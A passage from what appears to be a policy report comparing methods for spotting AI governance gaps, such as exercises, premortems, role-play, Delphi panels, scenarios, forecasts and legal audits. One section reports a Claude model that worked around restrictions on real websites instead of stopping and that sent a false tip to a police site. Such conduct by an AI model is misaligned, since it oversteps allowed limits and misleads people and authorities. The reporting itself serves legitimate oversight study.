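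An easy safeguard would be to give the same notes to a second analyst who had no part in the exercise, and to publish how far the two lists agree. *Capability-Based Planning* recommends something similar for larger panels. One person would argue in words how useful a capability is, and another would turn all such arguments into scores, so that differences between the scores would reflect what people think rather than how strictly they mark. Several people would also assess some of the same cases so the organisers could measure agreement.

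### Are exercises supposed to be right?

Organisers can reply that an exercise is meant to explore a problem, not to predict the future. Smith and colleagues consider games useful when nobody yet fully understands which factors matter in a policy problem or how they connect. The Robot Insurgency players, for example, asked how to shut down only some machines. That question was worth asking whether or not rogue agents ever attack Los Angeles, so it shouldn't be judged by how many predictions come true. Sutherland and colleagues defend horizon scanning similarly, as a way to consider what could plausibly happen.

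The exercise deliberately avoided judging how likely each emergency is. The defence of that choice is convincing for questions but less so for recommendations. Smith and colleagues present the capabilities and playbooks as possible areas for government investment. A government that spends money on ways to attack rogue AI agents cannot spend the same money on backup power for hospitals, and to choose between them, somebody has to judge how likely each emergency is.

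Exploratory findings can also be wrong, and people can check them without making predictions. To claim that a governance gap exists is to claim that the government lacks something and that having it would help. Government lawyers could check the first part today, for example by finding out whether any US agency may order a company to switch off its robots. Organisers can test the second part by giving the missing item to later groups of players, as RAND plans to do, and seeing whether their decisions improve. The share of an exercise's claimed gaps that pass both tests would be the closest equivalent to a hit rate, though it would not measure whether officials act on the confirmed gaps.

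### An informal check against events in 2026

Two accounts from autumn 2026 allow a rough comparison between the gaps that players named and what happened later. The comparison is informal and was made after the events, without criteria set in advance.

In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), the AI company Anthropic reported that its model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases, the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In one case, a Claude model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Fortune reported in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026) that the police called the two-month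 delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

The other account comes from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (November 2026). Attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models. The centre said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not novel, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen.

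| What players wanted | What happened in 2026 | Match |
|---|---|---|
| A way to tell whether an AI agent's attack was accidental or intentional (Robot Insurgency) | Claude acted on real websites in ways its developer had not intended | Fairly good |
| Regular information from developers (Europe); incident reporting (Canada) | Detecting and reporting the false tip took two months | Good |
| An answer to criminals who switch to an open-weight model (Europe) | Attackers used cheap open models | Good |
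| Stronger cyberdefences for critical infrastructure (Robot Insurgency) | Ordinary good practice would have stopped nearly all the attacks | Good |
| Ways to strike back at AI agents, and rules of engagement for fighting them (Robot Insurgency) | Neither account describes a need for them | None so far |

The less dramatic requests match events best. Anthropic could stop its own model by cutting off internet access, so no government had to search the world's data centres for agents. The British account suggests that many organisations would gain more from routine security work than from new powers designed for AI. However, a year without a catastrophe is weak evidence against preparing for one.

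The British account is also relevant to how many attacks, or how fast, would make a national crisis, which the European players could not settle. "A marked rise" is too vague to settle it. The resale of access also complicates the players' options, because a developer achieves little by closing a criminal's account if the criminal can buy access through someone else's.

The good matches between gaps and incidents are less impressive than they look. Players named dozens of gaps, so some will resemble almost any incident. Misuse of open-weight models and slow reporting were also familiar worries before the exercises. For a fairer test, organisers could state in each after-action report which events over the next two years would show that a gap matters and which would suggest that it does not. Someone outside the project could then score the results.

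## What do controlled experiments show about these techniques?

In controlled experiments that compare methods on the same problem, role-play in which people act out each side of a conflict has predicted real decisions about twice as accurately as game theory experts have. Delphi panels have usually been more accurate than a plain average of separate estimates. Critics assigned to disagree have done worse than people who actually disagree. The experiments test one technique at a time, often on students, and most use questions with known answers or plans that experts can grade. Officials looking for missing AI rules have no known answers to check against, so the results apply to them only in part.

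### Trials of a whole process

*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026) reports something close to a trial of a complete policy process. Each participant went through three processes in random order, each on an AI safety topic drawn at random from six. In one, an AI agent interviewed the participant and then spoke for them in a discussion. In another, a single AI interviewed the participant and wrote the policy alone. The third was a direct discussion. Participants changed their policy preferences after every process, but more after direct discussion than after sending an agent.

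This gives some support for having officials take part themselves, since those who send a substitute may learn less. But a changed preference is not necessarily a better one, and the experiment did not count missing rules or powers.

In two experiments on science funding and satellite cybersecurity, *The As-If Machine* (2026) found that personalised AI scenarios about policy risks made distant risks feel closer. It compared the scenarios with a story written by an expert and with an interactive placebo, such as an imagined meeting with a celebrity, with a target of 300 people for each version. Two hours in an invented AI crisis may have the same effect on players, whether or not the government has what it needs.

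Organisers of tabletop exercises have usually relied on weaker evidence than controlled experiments. *Research and Practice of Delivering Tabletop Exercises* (2024), a review, found six papers on evaluating the exercise itself. Some organisers asked trainees to reflect on the exercise afterwards, and others counted the trainees' actions and messages. These measures can show that people were busy or satisfied, but not what they would have found in an ordinary meeting.

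### Assigned critics and sincere ones

According to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), Schwenk found in a 1990 research review that people who heard a devil's advocate made better judgments than people who did not. An organiser who could invite a real opponent needs a comparison between devil's advocates and real opponents.

Spirituality & Health's *How to make the best decisions* (2018) describes an experiment that compared sincere dissent with assigned devil's advocacy. Participants discussed how much compensation to award in a case with group members whose messages the researchers had scripted. Two of these members agreed with the participant that the sum should be low. A third, person B, either agreed too or argued for a high sum. When B dissented, participants learned either that this was B's true opinion or that the experimenter had asked B to play devil's advocate. B's arguments were identical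 in both cases, so any difference in the participants' thinking came from what they believed about B.

*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) summarises an earlier study in which a devil's advocate seemed to make people think of further support for their original view instead of exploring alternatives. Nemeth and colleagues then ran a new experiment that measured the number and quality of the solutions people produced. It compared sincere dissent with three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose real opinion was unknown, one known to disagree with the assigned position, and one known to agree with it. Sincere dissent did better than all three. The result for the advocate who agreed with the assigned position is the most surprising, because it suggests that assigning someone an argument weakens it even when the speaker believes it.

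The CIA managers who opposed an official dissenter in the 1970s feared something similar. RAND's way of recruiting players for AI exercises tended to miss officials who think the danger from AI is exaggerated. Inviting a few of them would probably do more good than asking a worried analyst to play the sceptic.

The lesson applies less to a red team that reads a draft law. Nemeth and colleagues measured the thoughts that dissent prompted in other people, whereas a red team lists the faults it finds in the draft. If the team points out that developers can't see how people use an open-weight model, the ministry's lawyers can check this without knowing whether the critic was sincere.

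Organisers can also choose between forms of assigned criticism. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro gave 25 groups a complex planning task with no clear solution. Some groups used devil's advocacy and others used dialectical inquiry, which sets a plan against a counterplan built on opposite assumptions. The devil's advocacy groups produced better assumptions but took longer to finish their plans. The extra time is probably worthwhile for a law that will last ten years, but less so for a Cabinet responding to an ongoing attack.

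Intelligence agencies teach many such methods as "structured analytic techniques". *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* argues that agencies should test them in rigorous experiments. It says the common belief that an imperfect technique is better than nothing is probably wrong. A technique can do harm by taking time from better work or by creating the false confidence that the Ministry of Defence warns about.

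### Imagining that the plan has failed

In a premortem, the leader tells a team that its plan has failed badly, and each member writes down possible reasons before anyone shares theirs. In a 1989 experiment by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington, people who imagined that an event had certainly happened gave about 30 per cent more reasons for it than people who considered that it might happen. Collins, in *The premortem*, compares this result with the claim Klein based on it in a 2007 article. Klein wrote that "prospective hindsight" makes people 30 per cent better at correctly identifying the reasons for future outcomes, and supporters of premortems often repeat this. The experiment did not test that claim, because Mitchell and colleagues counted the reasons but did not assess their quality.

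Later experimenters mostly measured confidence. Collins describes a 2010 study by Veinott, Klein and Wiggins in which 178 university students assessed a lockdown plan for the H1N1 flu under five conditions. The premortem lowered their confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing pros and cons or listing only cons did. After the students suggested improvements, confidence rose most in the premortem group.

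Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, found a similar drop in confidence among 53 students who judged a university's response to a possible security breach. The effect size, d, was 0.81. It is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores, and researchers usually call 0.8 large. But lower confidence is an improvement only when people were too confident before. A premortem might also make officials doubt a good plan.

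Gallop's *How to Catch a Black Swan* reports the experiment closest to a search for governance gaps. It compared the premortem with brainstorming and found the premortem superior in three of the study's hypothesis tests. According to Collins, 101 experienced programme managers and engineers worked in randomly assigned teams of four to six. Each team had 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to fit a torpedo with a new kind of fuse, and to recommend changes. Senior academics scored the results without knowing which technique each team had used. The premortem teams found more risks that were both creative and plausible, and proposed better changes.

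The torpedo plan came from a real project, so the judges could check whether teams had named the serious, hard-to-predict risks that people had missed at the time. The premortem teams were also better at naming these risks. The participants were professionals, and the task was to find what a plan had left out, so this result should carry over to officials better than the results of the student studies. However, a torpedo project has one owner and a technical goal, while people disagree about what AI rules are for.

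A premortem can also lead people to blame the wrong causes. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021), a poster co-written with Annie Duke and Maurice Schweitzer, reports three preregistered studies and a pilot in which a total of 2,345 participants predicted sports results, set health goals or solved anagrams. The premortem reduced overconfidence, but participants blamed their imagined failures more on things outside their control, such as bad luck, than on their own skill or effort. They were also no more likely to act to improve their results.

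A ministry that imagines its AI policy failing might likewise blame a reckless developer or a foreign government and overlook its own decision not to hire engineers. The organiser could counter this by asking what the ministry could have changed about each cause. Gandhi's participants were explaining their own failures, so outsiders would have less reason to make excuses.

It is unclear whether officials need to meet for a premortem. In a second experiment with 43 students, Keysor and colleagues found no significant difference in confidence between those who did a premortem alone and those who did it in groups. They take this as a sign that working in a group did no harm. With so few students, though, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference in either direction.

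Backcasting, which some of RAND's groups used, also starts from an imagined outcome. The closest experiments test planning backwards from a goal. In four of them, Wiese, Buehler and Griffin's *Backward planning* found that planning backwards led people to predict longer completion times than planning forwards did. In the one experiment that tested for optimistic bias, planning backwards also reduced it. Backward planning may therefore help officials judge how early they must start writing an emergency power, but the experiments don't show that it helps them notice that the power is missing.

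### Acting out a conflict

Kesten Green tested role-play on real conflicts with the names disguised. His first study, *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (2002), found that role-play predicted the parties' decisions better than game theorists did. Critics suggested that some kinds of conflict might suit game theory better, so *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green, 2005) added three conflicts of types that game theorists had tried to predict.

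One was a dispute between Iraq and Syria in 1975. Syria had dammed the Euphrates, both countries were massing troops on the border, and Saudi Arabia had called them to talks. Forecasters chose from a list of outcomes: Iraq would declare war, Iraq would bomb the dam, or Syria would release more water. In the role-play, which Green calls simulated interaction, students played the two sides and dealt with each other, and their final decision counted as the forecast. Other students and the game theorists only read the description before choosing.

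The table gives the percentage of correct forecasts for the eight conflicts in which the parties interacted.

| Conflict | Chance | Students' judgment | Game theorists | Role-play by students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists protest over public funding | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| American football players' pay | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
| Appliance maker wants to sell through supermarkets | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
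| Telephone company takeover | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
| Managers decide on investment in new plants | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
| Employee disputes a pay grade | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
| Iraq and Syria dispute river water | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
| Nurses' pay and conditions | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
| Average | 28 | 31 | 31 | 62 |

Role-play predicted the outcome more accurately than the game theorists in all eight conflicts. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of this would be about 1 in 256. Repeating the role-play helped further, because the most common simulated outcome was correct in seven of the eight conflicts, compared with three for the game theorists' most common choice.

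Green compared 106 forecasts by experts with 169 by novices in *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts* and found the experts little better. Structured analogies, a method of reasoning from similar past conflicts, do seem to help and are cheaper than role-play. In *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*, people who used them were right 45 per cent of the time.

Imagining the other side's position without acting it out does not seem to help people predict decisions in a conflict. In *Role Thinking*, 27 naval postgraduate students and 103 undergraduates considered how each party in nine conflicts would see its situation, then predicted the decisions. The naval students were right 31 per cent of the time and the undergraduates 33 per cent, against 28 per cent for guessing. Groups who acted out the same conflicts were right 60 per cent of the time.

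Green's results cast doubt on part of RAND's format. In Robot Insurgency, all the players are on the American side and discuss what China might do, which is much closer to role thinking than to role-play. If the findings depend on what China would do, some players should represent Beijing and negotiate with the rest. The NATO exercise in Poland and the game Intelligence Rising are closer to Green's role-play because both have opposing teams.

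Green's method would also suit a narrower question about regulation. Before requiring developers to report misuse within three days, a ministry could have one group play the regulator and another play a company that would rather not report. Repeating this with new groups might show how companies would respond. The method would be less informative about a rogue AI agent, because participants know less about how such an agent would behave than about how people in a union or a government would.

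Even with human opponents, these results warrant caution. Green tested only eight conflicts. The game theorists apparently did not build formal models, so Green compared role-play with their judgment, not with game theory as a method. Green also wrote most of the lists of possible decisions after the conflicts had ended, and the lists always included the correct answer or something close to it. Officials looking for a governance gap have no such list. Role-play could be good at predicting which known option people will choose but no better than discussion at producing an option nobody has thought of.

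### Language models as opponents

If the benefit comes from having an opponent, an organiser might want a language model to play one. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) cites a 2024 comparison of language models with national security experts in a US-China crisis scenario. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the scenario was framed. They also did not respond meaningfully to differences between opponents.

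The models that Solopova and colleagues tested, by contrast, mostly appealed to cooperation and stability. The two results are hard to reconcile without a common test, because the studies used different models, crises and human players. The choice of model may explain part of the difference. *AI Arms and Influence* also describes tournaments of a simple game of cooperation and betrayal, with nearly 32,000 decisions. There, Google's Gemini exploited cooperative opponents, OpenAI's models kept cooperating even when this hurt them, and Anthropic's Claude adapted flexibly. The paper reports similar patterns of behavior in newer models that played leaders in simulated nuclear crises.

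The choice of model to play the Chinese government may therefore determine how aggressively it acts in the exercise. Running the same exercise with several models would show which findings depend on that choice, but to learn which model behaves most like the Chinese government, organisers need to compare current models with human specialists on China.

### Delphi against an ordinary meeting

Gene Rowe and George Wright counted which method was more accurate in each published experiment on Delphi. In *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999), they report that in twelve studies Delphi was more accurate than the average judgment of people who never interacted, while it was less accurate in two and tied in two. Against ordinary discussion groups, it was more accurate in five studies, less accurate in one and tied in two. Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, give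 only one tie, but Delphi was still more accurate in most of the studies.

A ministry will care most about the comparison with ordinary discussion, since it would otherwise hold an ordinary meeting, but the evidence for that comparison is thin. If the two methods were equally good, six studies with a clear winner would still produce a split at least as uneven as five to one about 22 per cent of the time. A split of twelve to two would occur only about 1 per cent of the time. Neither count measures the size of the advantage.

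Delphi has not consistently done better than other structured methods. The nominal group technique lets people talk between private estimates, much as the conservation scans and the IDEA protocol do. It did better than Delphi in two studies, worse in one and about the same in three. A panel that can't afford to meet in person therefore has no strong reason to expect less accurate judgments from Delphi questionnaires.

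The feedback organisers give the panel seems to matter more. In a 1996 experiment, Rowe and Wright gave some people the group's average estimates, others the reasons behind the estimates, and others nothing. Those who received reasons changed their forecasts less often, but when they did, the new forecasts tended to be more accurate. This supports circulating the arguments on each side, as a policy Delphi does. The European policy Delphi on AI, which shared only general findings, probably lost some of this benefit.

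Participants' knowledge of the subject also affects their accuracy. Rowe and Wright cite a 1971 study in which staff of a computing company and naval personnel estimated facts over several rounds. Their accuracy improved on questions from their own field and declined on others. This finding supports the decision to let experts in the Delphi on 24 AI risks assess only the risks they knew about.

Agreement in a Delphi is a poor guide to accuracy. *The Delphi technique as forecasting* (2014), a summary of the 1999 review, mentions one study in which panellists moved their estimates towards the group without really changing their minds, and another in which experts with extreme views were more likely to drop out. The organisers of the 24-risk Delphi could check for the second problem by comparing the early answers of the 58 experts who missed a round with everyone else's.

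The most serious limitation for governance panels is that the experiments left out the open first round of a classical Delphi, in which panellists say which issues matter before anyone writes a questionnaire. According to the 2014 summary, none of the 27 studies in the review followed the classical procedure. Most gave panellists a finished list of questions, and some used questions about facts such as the diameters of planets. The experiments therefore provide evidence about scoring and rescoring a list, but almost none about whether a panel will put the right governance gaps on it.

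Research on IDEA has the same limitation. *Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process*, written by people who helped develop the protocol, reports that IDEA has helped groups accurately predict which research findings will hold up when other scientists repeat the study. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* adds that IDEA did well in early comparisons with prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes. Both results concern questions whose answers eventually become known, whereas the bioengineering panel used IDEA to score new issues.

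*Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* cites evidence that more confident people are no more accurate on average. On almost any panel, a chair who follows the most confident expert is therefore unlikely to do better than one who combines everyone's judgments.

### How to test a search for gaps

Critiques of a new policy are hard to score because its real weaknesses aren't yet known. Gallop's torpedo study suggests using a past policy whose weaknesses are now well documented. Researchers could disguise the original text and give it to groups that use different methods. Outsiders would then count how many of the real weaknesses each group found, and how many of its other objections were sound. Researchers would have to exclude participants who recognised the policy, as Green did in his work on conflicts, so a famous example such as Britain's pandemic plan would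 not work.

The main obstacle to controlled experiments is the number of groups they need. People in the same workshop influence each other, so ten players in one room count as one result. If RAND had split its 52 runs in one year evenly between two formats, it would have had the usual 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if the effect size (d) was about 0.8 or more. To detect an effect of 0.5, researchers would need about 64 groups for each format. With ten players in each group, that is 1,280 people, far more senior officials than anyone could recruit. Teams of five would halve that number, and researchers could test a document review with mid-level officials or law students before asking ministers to take part.

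## How do they compare with scenarios, forecasting and other methods?

Controlled experiments compare ways of running a meeting, but a ministry also has to decide whether scenarios, a forecast or a legal review would serve it better than a meeting. Nobody appears to have tested all these methods on the same governance question, so a comparison has to start from what each one produces.

Suppose criminals are using an open-weight model for mass cyberattacks, and a minister asks who may act and by what means. A tabletop exercise would give the minister a list of things players looked for and could not find. The list from the FlowGPT exercises, which dealt with almost the same crisis, included an agreed threshold for declaring an emergency. The exercise would not show whether the government really lacks these things, because players may not know the law.

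A horizon-scanning panel would probably reject the question, because attacks that are already happening score low on novelty. It might suggest a related issue instead, such as insurers refusing to pay for damage by AI agents. That wouldn't help the minister this week, but the minister could be asking about it next year.

### Scenario sets

Scenarios instead help show whether the minister's powers would still be useful if the world changed. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five possible versions of 2030 that departments can test their policies against.

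The office made its first set of scenarios in 2023 with more than 70 experts. They chose five "critical uncertainties", factors that matter greatly and are hard to predict: AI's capability, who has access to it, its safety, how widely people use it, and geopolitics. For each, they defined two extreme outcomes, which gave 2⁵ = 32 combinations. The team compared every outcome with every other and threw out combinations that were implausible or incoherent, which left 13. The experts then voted for the five they found most diverse and informative.

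For the June 2026 update, the office made job losses a sixth uncertainty, separate from adoption, because people can use AI widely without losing their jobs to it. It also rewrote every scenario and scored each one from 1 to 5 on every uncertainty.

Two of the scenarios are especially useful for the minister's question. In both Slow Burn and Open Frontier, AI progress slows and capability scores 1. But access scores 3 in Slow Burn and 5 in Open Frontier, where open-weight models have nearly caught up with the best closed ones. Security scores 4 in Slow Burn, where AI-enabled attacks are common but defenders mostly keep pace. It scores only 2 in Open Frontier, where AI can run cyber campaigns that last for weeks, users easily strip the safeguards from open models, and Western rules have little effect on the leading Chinese systems. Comparing the two would show the minister that a power over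 British developers achieves little in Open Frontier, while help with finding and fixing software flaws is useful in both.

The scenarios contain no officials, statutes or telephone numbers, so a minister cannot use them to find out who has the authority to act. The office deliberately left out any action by the UK government so that departments could test their own plans against a clean background. This makes sense for a test, but it makes Open Frontier unsuitable as a prediction, because a real government would almost certainly respond to years of such attacks. The office also gives no probabilities, so a department with money for only one of two measures has to get its estimate of likelihood elsewhere.

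According to Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026), departments should also ask how they would know that one of these futures was approaching, and what they would have to monitor. The office also recommends backcasting, but from a future the team wants, which should reveal missing investments. RAND's players worked back from a disaster, which should reveal missing precautions.

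Most scenarios are hard to mark right or wrong. An exception is AI 2027, a single detailed story by the AI Futures Project about very fast AI progress, with many numerical predictions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that actual progress on the measurable items was about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. By July 2026, they had raised this estimate to about 75 per cent. They were grading their own work, but anyone can check the numbers. A government could add a few such predictions to each of its scenarios and check after a year which scenario was closest to events.

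### A matrix of crises and capabilities

Defence and homeland security planners already use capability-based planning, in which they consider many possible crises and work out what a government would have to be able to do in each. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (August 2026) piloted this method for AI. The researchers used preset axes to collect just under thirty scenarios about cyberattacks, biological threats, loss of control over AI and concentration of power.

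They defined a capability as an action plus a target. "Contain" plus "deployment", for example, means cutting off a model that people are using. There were 65 such capabilities, and a rater answers five questions about each one in each scenario:

- Does the crisis create a need for it?
- Could a competent government put it together in time without having prepared?
- Would the response fail without it because nothing else could take its place?
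- How effective would it be, from 1 (much the same as doing nothing) to 3 (it changes the course of the crisis)?
- How much harm would it do, from 1 (only money and effort) to 3 (damage that lasts for years or falls on people who faced little of the danger)?

The government then picks a decision rule. Under the "no-regret" rule, a capability earns a point for each scenario that requires it, provided its effectiveness is at least 2 and its harm at most 2. The "decisive-only" rule raises the minimum effectiveness to 3. Here is an invented example in which two versions of the cyberattack each require the same two capabilities.

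| Capability | Criminals use the developer's servers | Criminals run their own copies | No-regret points | Decisive-only points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut off access to the model | Effectiveness 3, harm 2 | Effectiveness 1, harm 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Put agencies under one lead | Effectiveness 2, harm 1 | Effectiveness 2, harm 1 | 2 | 0 |

Coordination ranks first under one rule, while cutting off access ranks first under the other. The pilot showed a similar split. Mobilising institutions, one of the two top-ranked capabilities under most rules, met the decisive-only rule in 4 per cent of scenarios. Containing deployment met it in 32 per cent, more than any other capability. So coordination seems to help in most crises but end very few. It is also easy to prepare, and the researchers suggest that governments name a lead institution for each kind of crisis now and check which contacts they have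 with AI companies and foreign regulators.

The matrix helps the minister with the second half of the question, "with what". It is somewhat reassuring about cyberattacks, where the gap between what the crises demanded and what a government could improvise was 36 per cent, compared with 62 per cent for loss of control. But the researchers assumed a generally competent government and left each country's actual powers and staff to a separate audit, so the matrix doesn't answer "who may act". They could not find any body in Britain responsible for working out which AI capabilities the departments collectively need.

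The results are limited because the team rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities. A full matrix of 65 capabilities and 28 scenarios has 1,820 cells, so even three raters would have to make 5,460 assessments in total. The researchers say that expert time is the main constraint. They tried using language models as extra raters, but someone would first have to check the models' ratings against those of experts.

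A larger panel would not fix every weakness. Because all scenarios count equally, the ranking would still favour capabilities for whichever threat has the most scenarios, as the American list did with terrorism. The ranking can also mislead a government that buys from the top until the money runs out. In some loss-of-control scenarios, the raters considered 12 of the 13 capabilities indispensable, so a government with 11 of them could still fail. The matrix also does not show when to pay for a capability needed only if AI develops in a certain way.

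### Forecasts

A forecaster would give the minister numbers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey of AI experts, the public and superforecasters (people with an outstanding record of predicting world events). The FBI recorded nearly $21 billion in losses from cybercrime for 2025. The median expert expected $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. Such figures help a finance ministry decide how much to spend on cyber defence, but they contain no information about powers.

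The same experts gave a 50 per cent chance that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the first release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended all foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. This did not count because both models had already been released. An official looking for powers would have found the directive more interesting than the forecast, because it showed that a government could use export controls to cut off access to a model. Those controls would not have helped against an open-weight model that criminals had already downloaded.

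The main advantage of forecasts is that anyone can score them. A common measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), so lower is better. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters in a 2022 tournament had given this a 2.3 per cent chance, for a score of (1 − 0.023)², or 0.95. The experts had given it 8.6 per cent, for a score of 0.84. Someone who answered 50 per cent to every question would score 0.25.

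That was an especially bad miss, but the other AI forecasts were also too low. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 questions from the tournament with known answers. Superforecasters had given an average chance of 9.7 per cent to the AI results that occurred on four benchmarks, and experts 24.6 per cent. However, they expected too much of green hydrogen and carbon capture. Overall, individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that the current trend continues. The group's median forecast was much more accurate than individual forecasts, which is a reason to pay for a panel instead of a single expert.

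In *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) scored 18 months of more recent forecasts. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress the most, AI experts had been somewhat closer, and leaders of AI companies had been a little too optimistic. Todd, who was more optimistic about AI progress than most, had expected AI to score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94 per cent by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. According to Todd, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems by October 2026.

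Todd chose which forecasts to include, and many of them depend on the same underlying trend, so the dozens of failures are not independent. Most forecasters were also right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP and employment.

A panel's forecasts can become outdated before its survey closes. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), published in June, the median expert expected that by the end of 2026 AI could complete software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours, with 80 per cent success. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, the evaluation group METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes. The panel's median date for artificial general intelligence, on a demanding definition and assuming that it arrives this century, was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Ministers should not take the 2050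 median to mean that they can safely wait, because the experts' distribution put a quarter of the probability before about 2039, and panels like this one have mostly predicted that AI capabilities would arrive later than they did.

Another group did better over a shorter period. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covers 421 people, mostly early in their careers and expecting fast progress. They predicted a score of 40 per cent on FrontierMath by the end of 2025, and the result was 40.7. But even with their expectations of fast progress, they were too cautious about cyberattacks. Their largest benchmark error was on Cybench, a set of tasks from professional hacking competitions, where they predicted 62 per cent and AI reached 82. Epoch AI suggests that some had assumed companies would be reluctant to publish a score that made their models look dangerous.

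Forecasters can answer only the questions somebody has thought to ask. Nobody is likely to ask how likely it is that two ministries will each expect the other to contact the website hosting an AI model that a criminal is using. Once an exercise has exposed that confusion, a forecaster could estimate how soon it is likely to matter.

Doing well on short-term questions also doesn't justify trusting someone's estimate of catastrophic risk. In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on questions with known answers had almost no correlation with how likely they thought disasters were by 2100.

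### Early-warning indicators

Officials cannot tell from a forecast date what to watch, as Cremer and Whittlestone (2021) point out in *Artificial Canaries*. They propose looking for "canaries", milestones that warn of a larger change. Experts first name milestones on the way to that change, then draw arrows from each milestone to the ones it would make possible. A milestone with arrows to many others is a canary. Cremer and Whittlestone advise asking people only about what they know. A machine-learning researcher, for example, should describe the limits of today's methods instead of guessing at the steps to human-level AI.

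For mass cyberattacks, an invented map might include "an open-weight model can carry out a whole break-in without help", with arrows leading to "people with no technical skill can attack companies", "one gang can attack thousands of targets at once" and "attackers no longer depend on a developer's account". Officials could test every new open-weight model for this ability and agree beforehand what they would do when a model showed it. An indicator like this supplies the trigger that European and Canadian players asked for.

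Indicators are hard to build. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that benchmarks often miss important abilities, which makes it difficult to translate a score into a level of risk and even harder to set a clear red line. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) identifies a lack of real-time indicators for sudden gains in capability. It suggests several, including the share of code written by AI and the number and length of experiments that AI agents run. The leading companies are best placed to measure these, so a government that relied on them would need those companies to share the figures. Open-weight models are easier to assess because a government laboratory can download and test them itself.

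Cremer and Whittlestone call their method a prototype, and their two examples illustrate it but don't test whether canaries give useful warning. The minister faces attacks that have already begun, so indicators could at most show whether the situation is getting worse.

### Incident databases

The minister could use an incident database to find out whether something similar has happened before, who was hurt and which company's model was involved. The database is also a good check on an exercise's scenario. If hundreds of real attacks look nothing like the scenario, the organisers should have a reason for the difference.

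Such databases capture only some AI incidents. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) sets out six stages that an incident must pass to be included. Someone must detect the harm, recognise it as a failure of AI, record it and report it. The database must then pick up the report, and the case must fit its definitions. If 80 per cent of the incidents that reached each stage passed it, only 26 per cent (0.8⁶) would end up in the database.

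An attack with an open-weight model is likely to drop out at the second stage, because investigators may find the break-in without learning that a model planned it, and no developer has a log of what happened on the criminals' own machines. Dramatic, plainly AI-related cases with vocal English-speaking victims have the best chance of inclusion. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which draws on 1,901 recorded incidents, warns that reliance on media coverage over-represents large English-speaking AI companies. A rise in the number of recorded incidents may therefore reflect more attacks or only more press coverage.

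The records also tend to lack the detail a regulator would need. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that public databases mostly hold general information, which is enough to sort cases into broad types, and that developers can collect much fuller data on their own systems. Compulsory reporting, like the kind the EU requires for the most powerful general-purpose models, should help authorities find out why an agent misbehaved.

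### Legal reviews and readiness audits

"Who may act?" is first a question for lawyers. They would list the possible actions and, for each, find the law that permits it, the official who may take it, the conditions, and how long it would take. They would also have to identify whom each power applies to. In an open-weight attack, the possible targets are the developer, the websites that host the model's files, the companies that rent computing power to the criminals, and the criminals themselves. Even if officials have the power to make the developer withdraw its model, using it may achieve almost nothing, because the copies remain. Schwab and colleagues' mapping of twenty jurisdictions shows that such work is feasible on a large scale, but a minister would need a much narrower version, for one country and one kind of crisis.

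A legal review can't establish whether the official who holds a power knows about it, has staff on duty at the weekend, or would dare to use it. A readiness audit covers some of this by checking for institutions and actions as well as laws. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) examined 24 countries, including the United States, China, Britain, Brazil and Ethiopia. Its writing group, mostly from Chinese research institutions, checked up to 130 yes-or-no facts for each country and sorted them into 22 indicators with five grades. The report sensibly considers whether a law is used as well as whether it exists, so a country with an AI law but no record of regulators investigating or penalising a specific AI product can get no higher than the middle grade for its laws.

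The table gives the share of countries with "relatively stable arrangements", the top two grades, for the indicators closest to the minister's problem.

| Arrangement | Share of the 24 countries |
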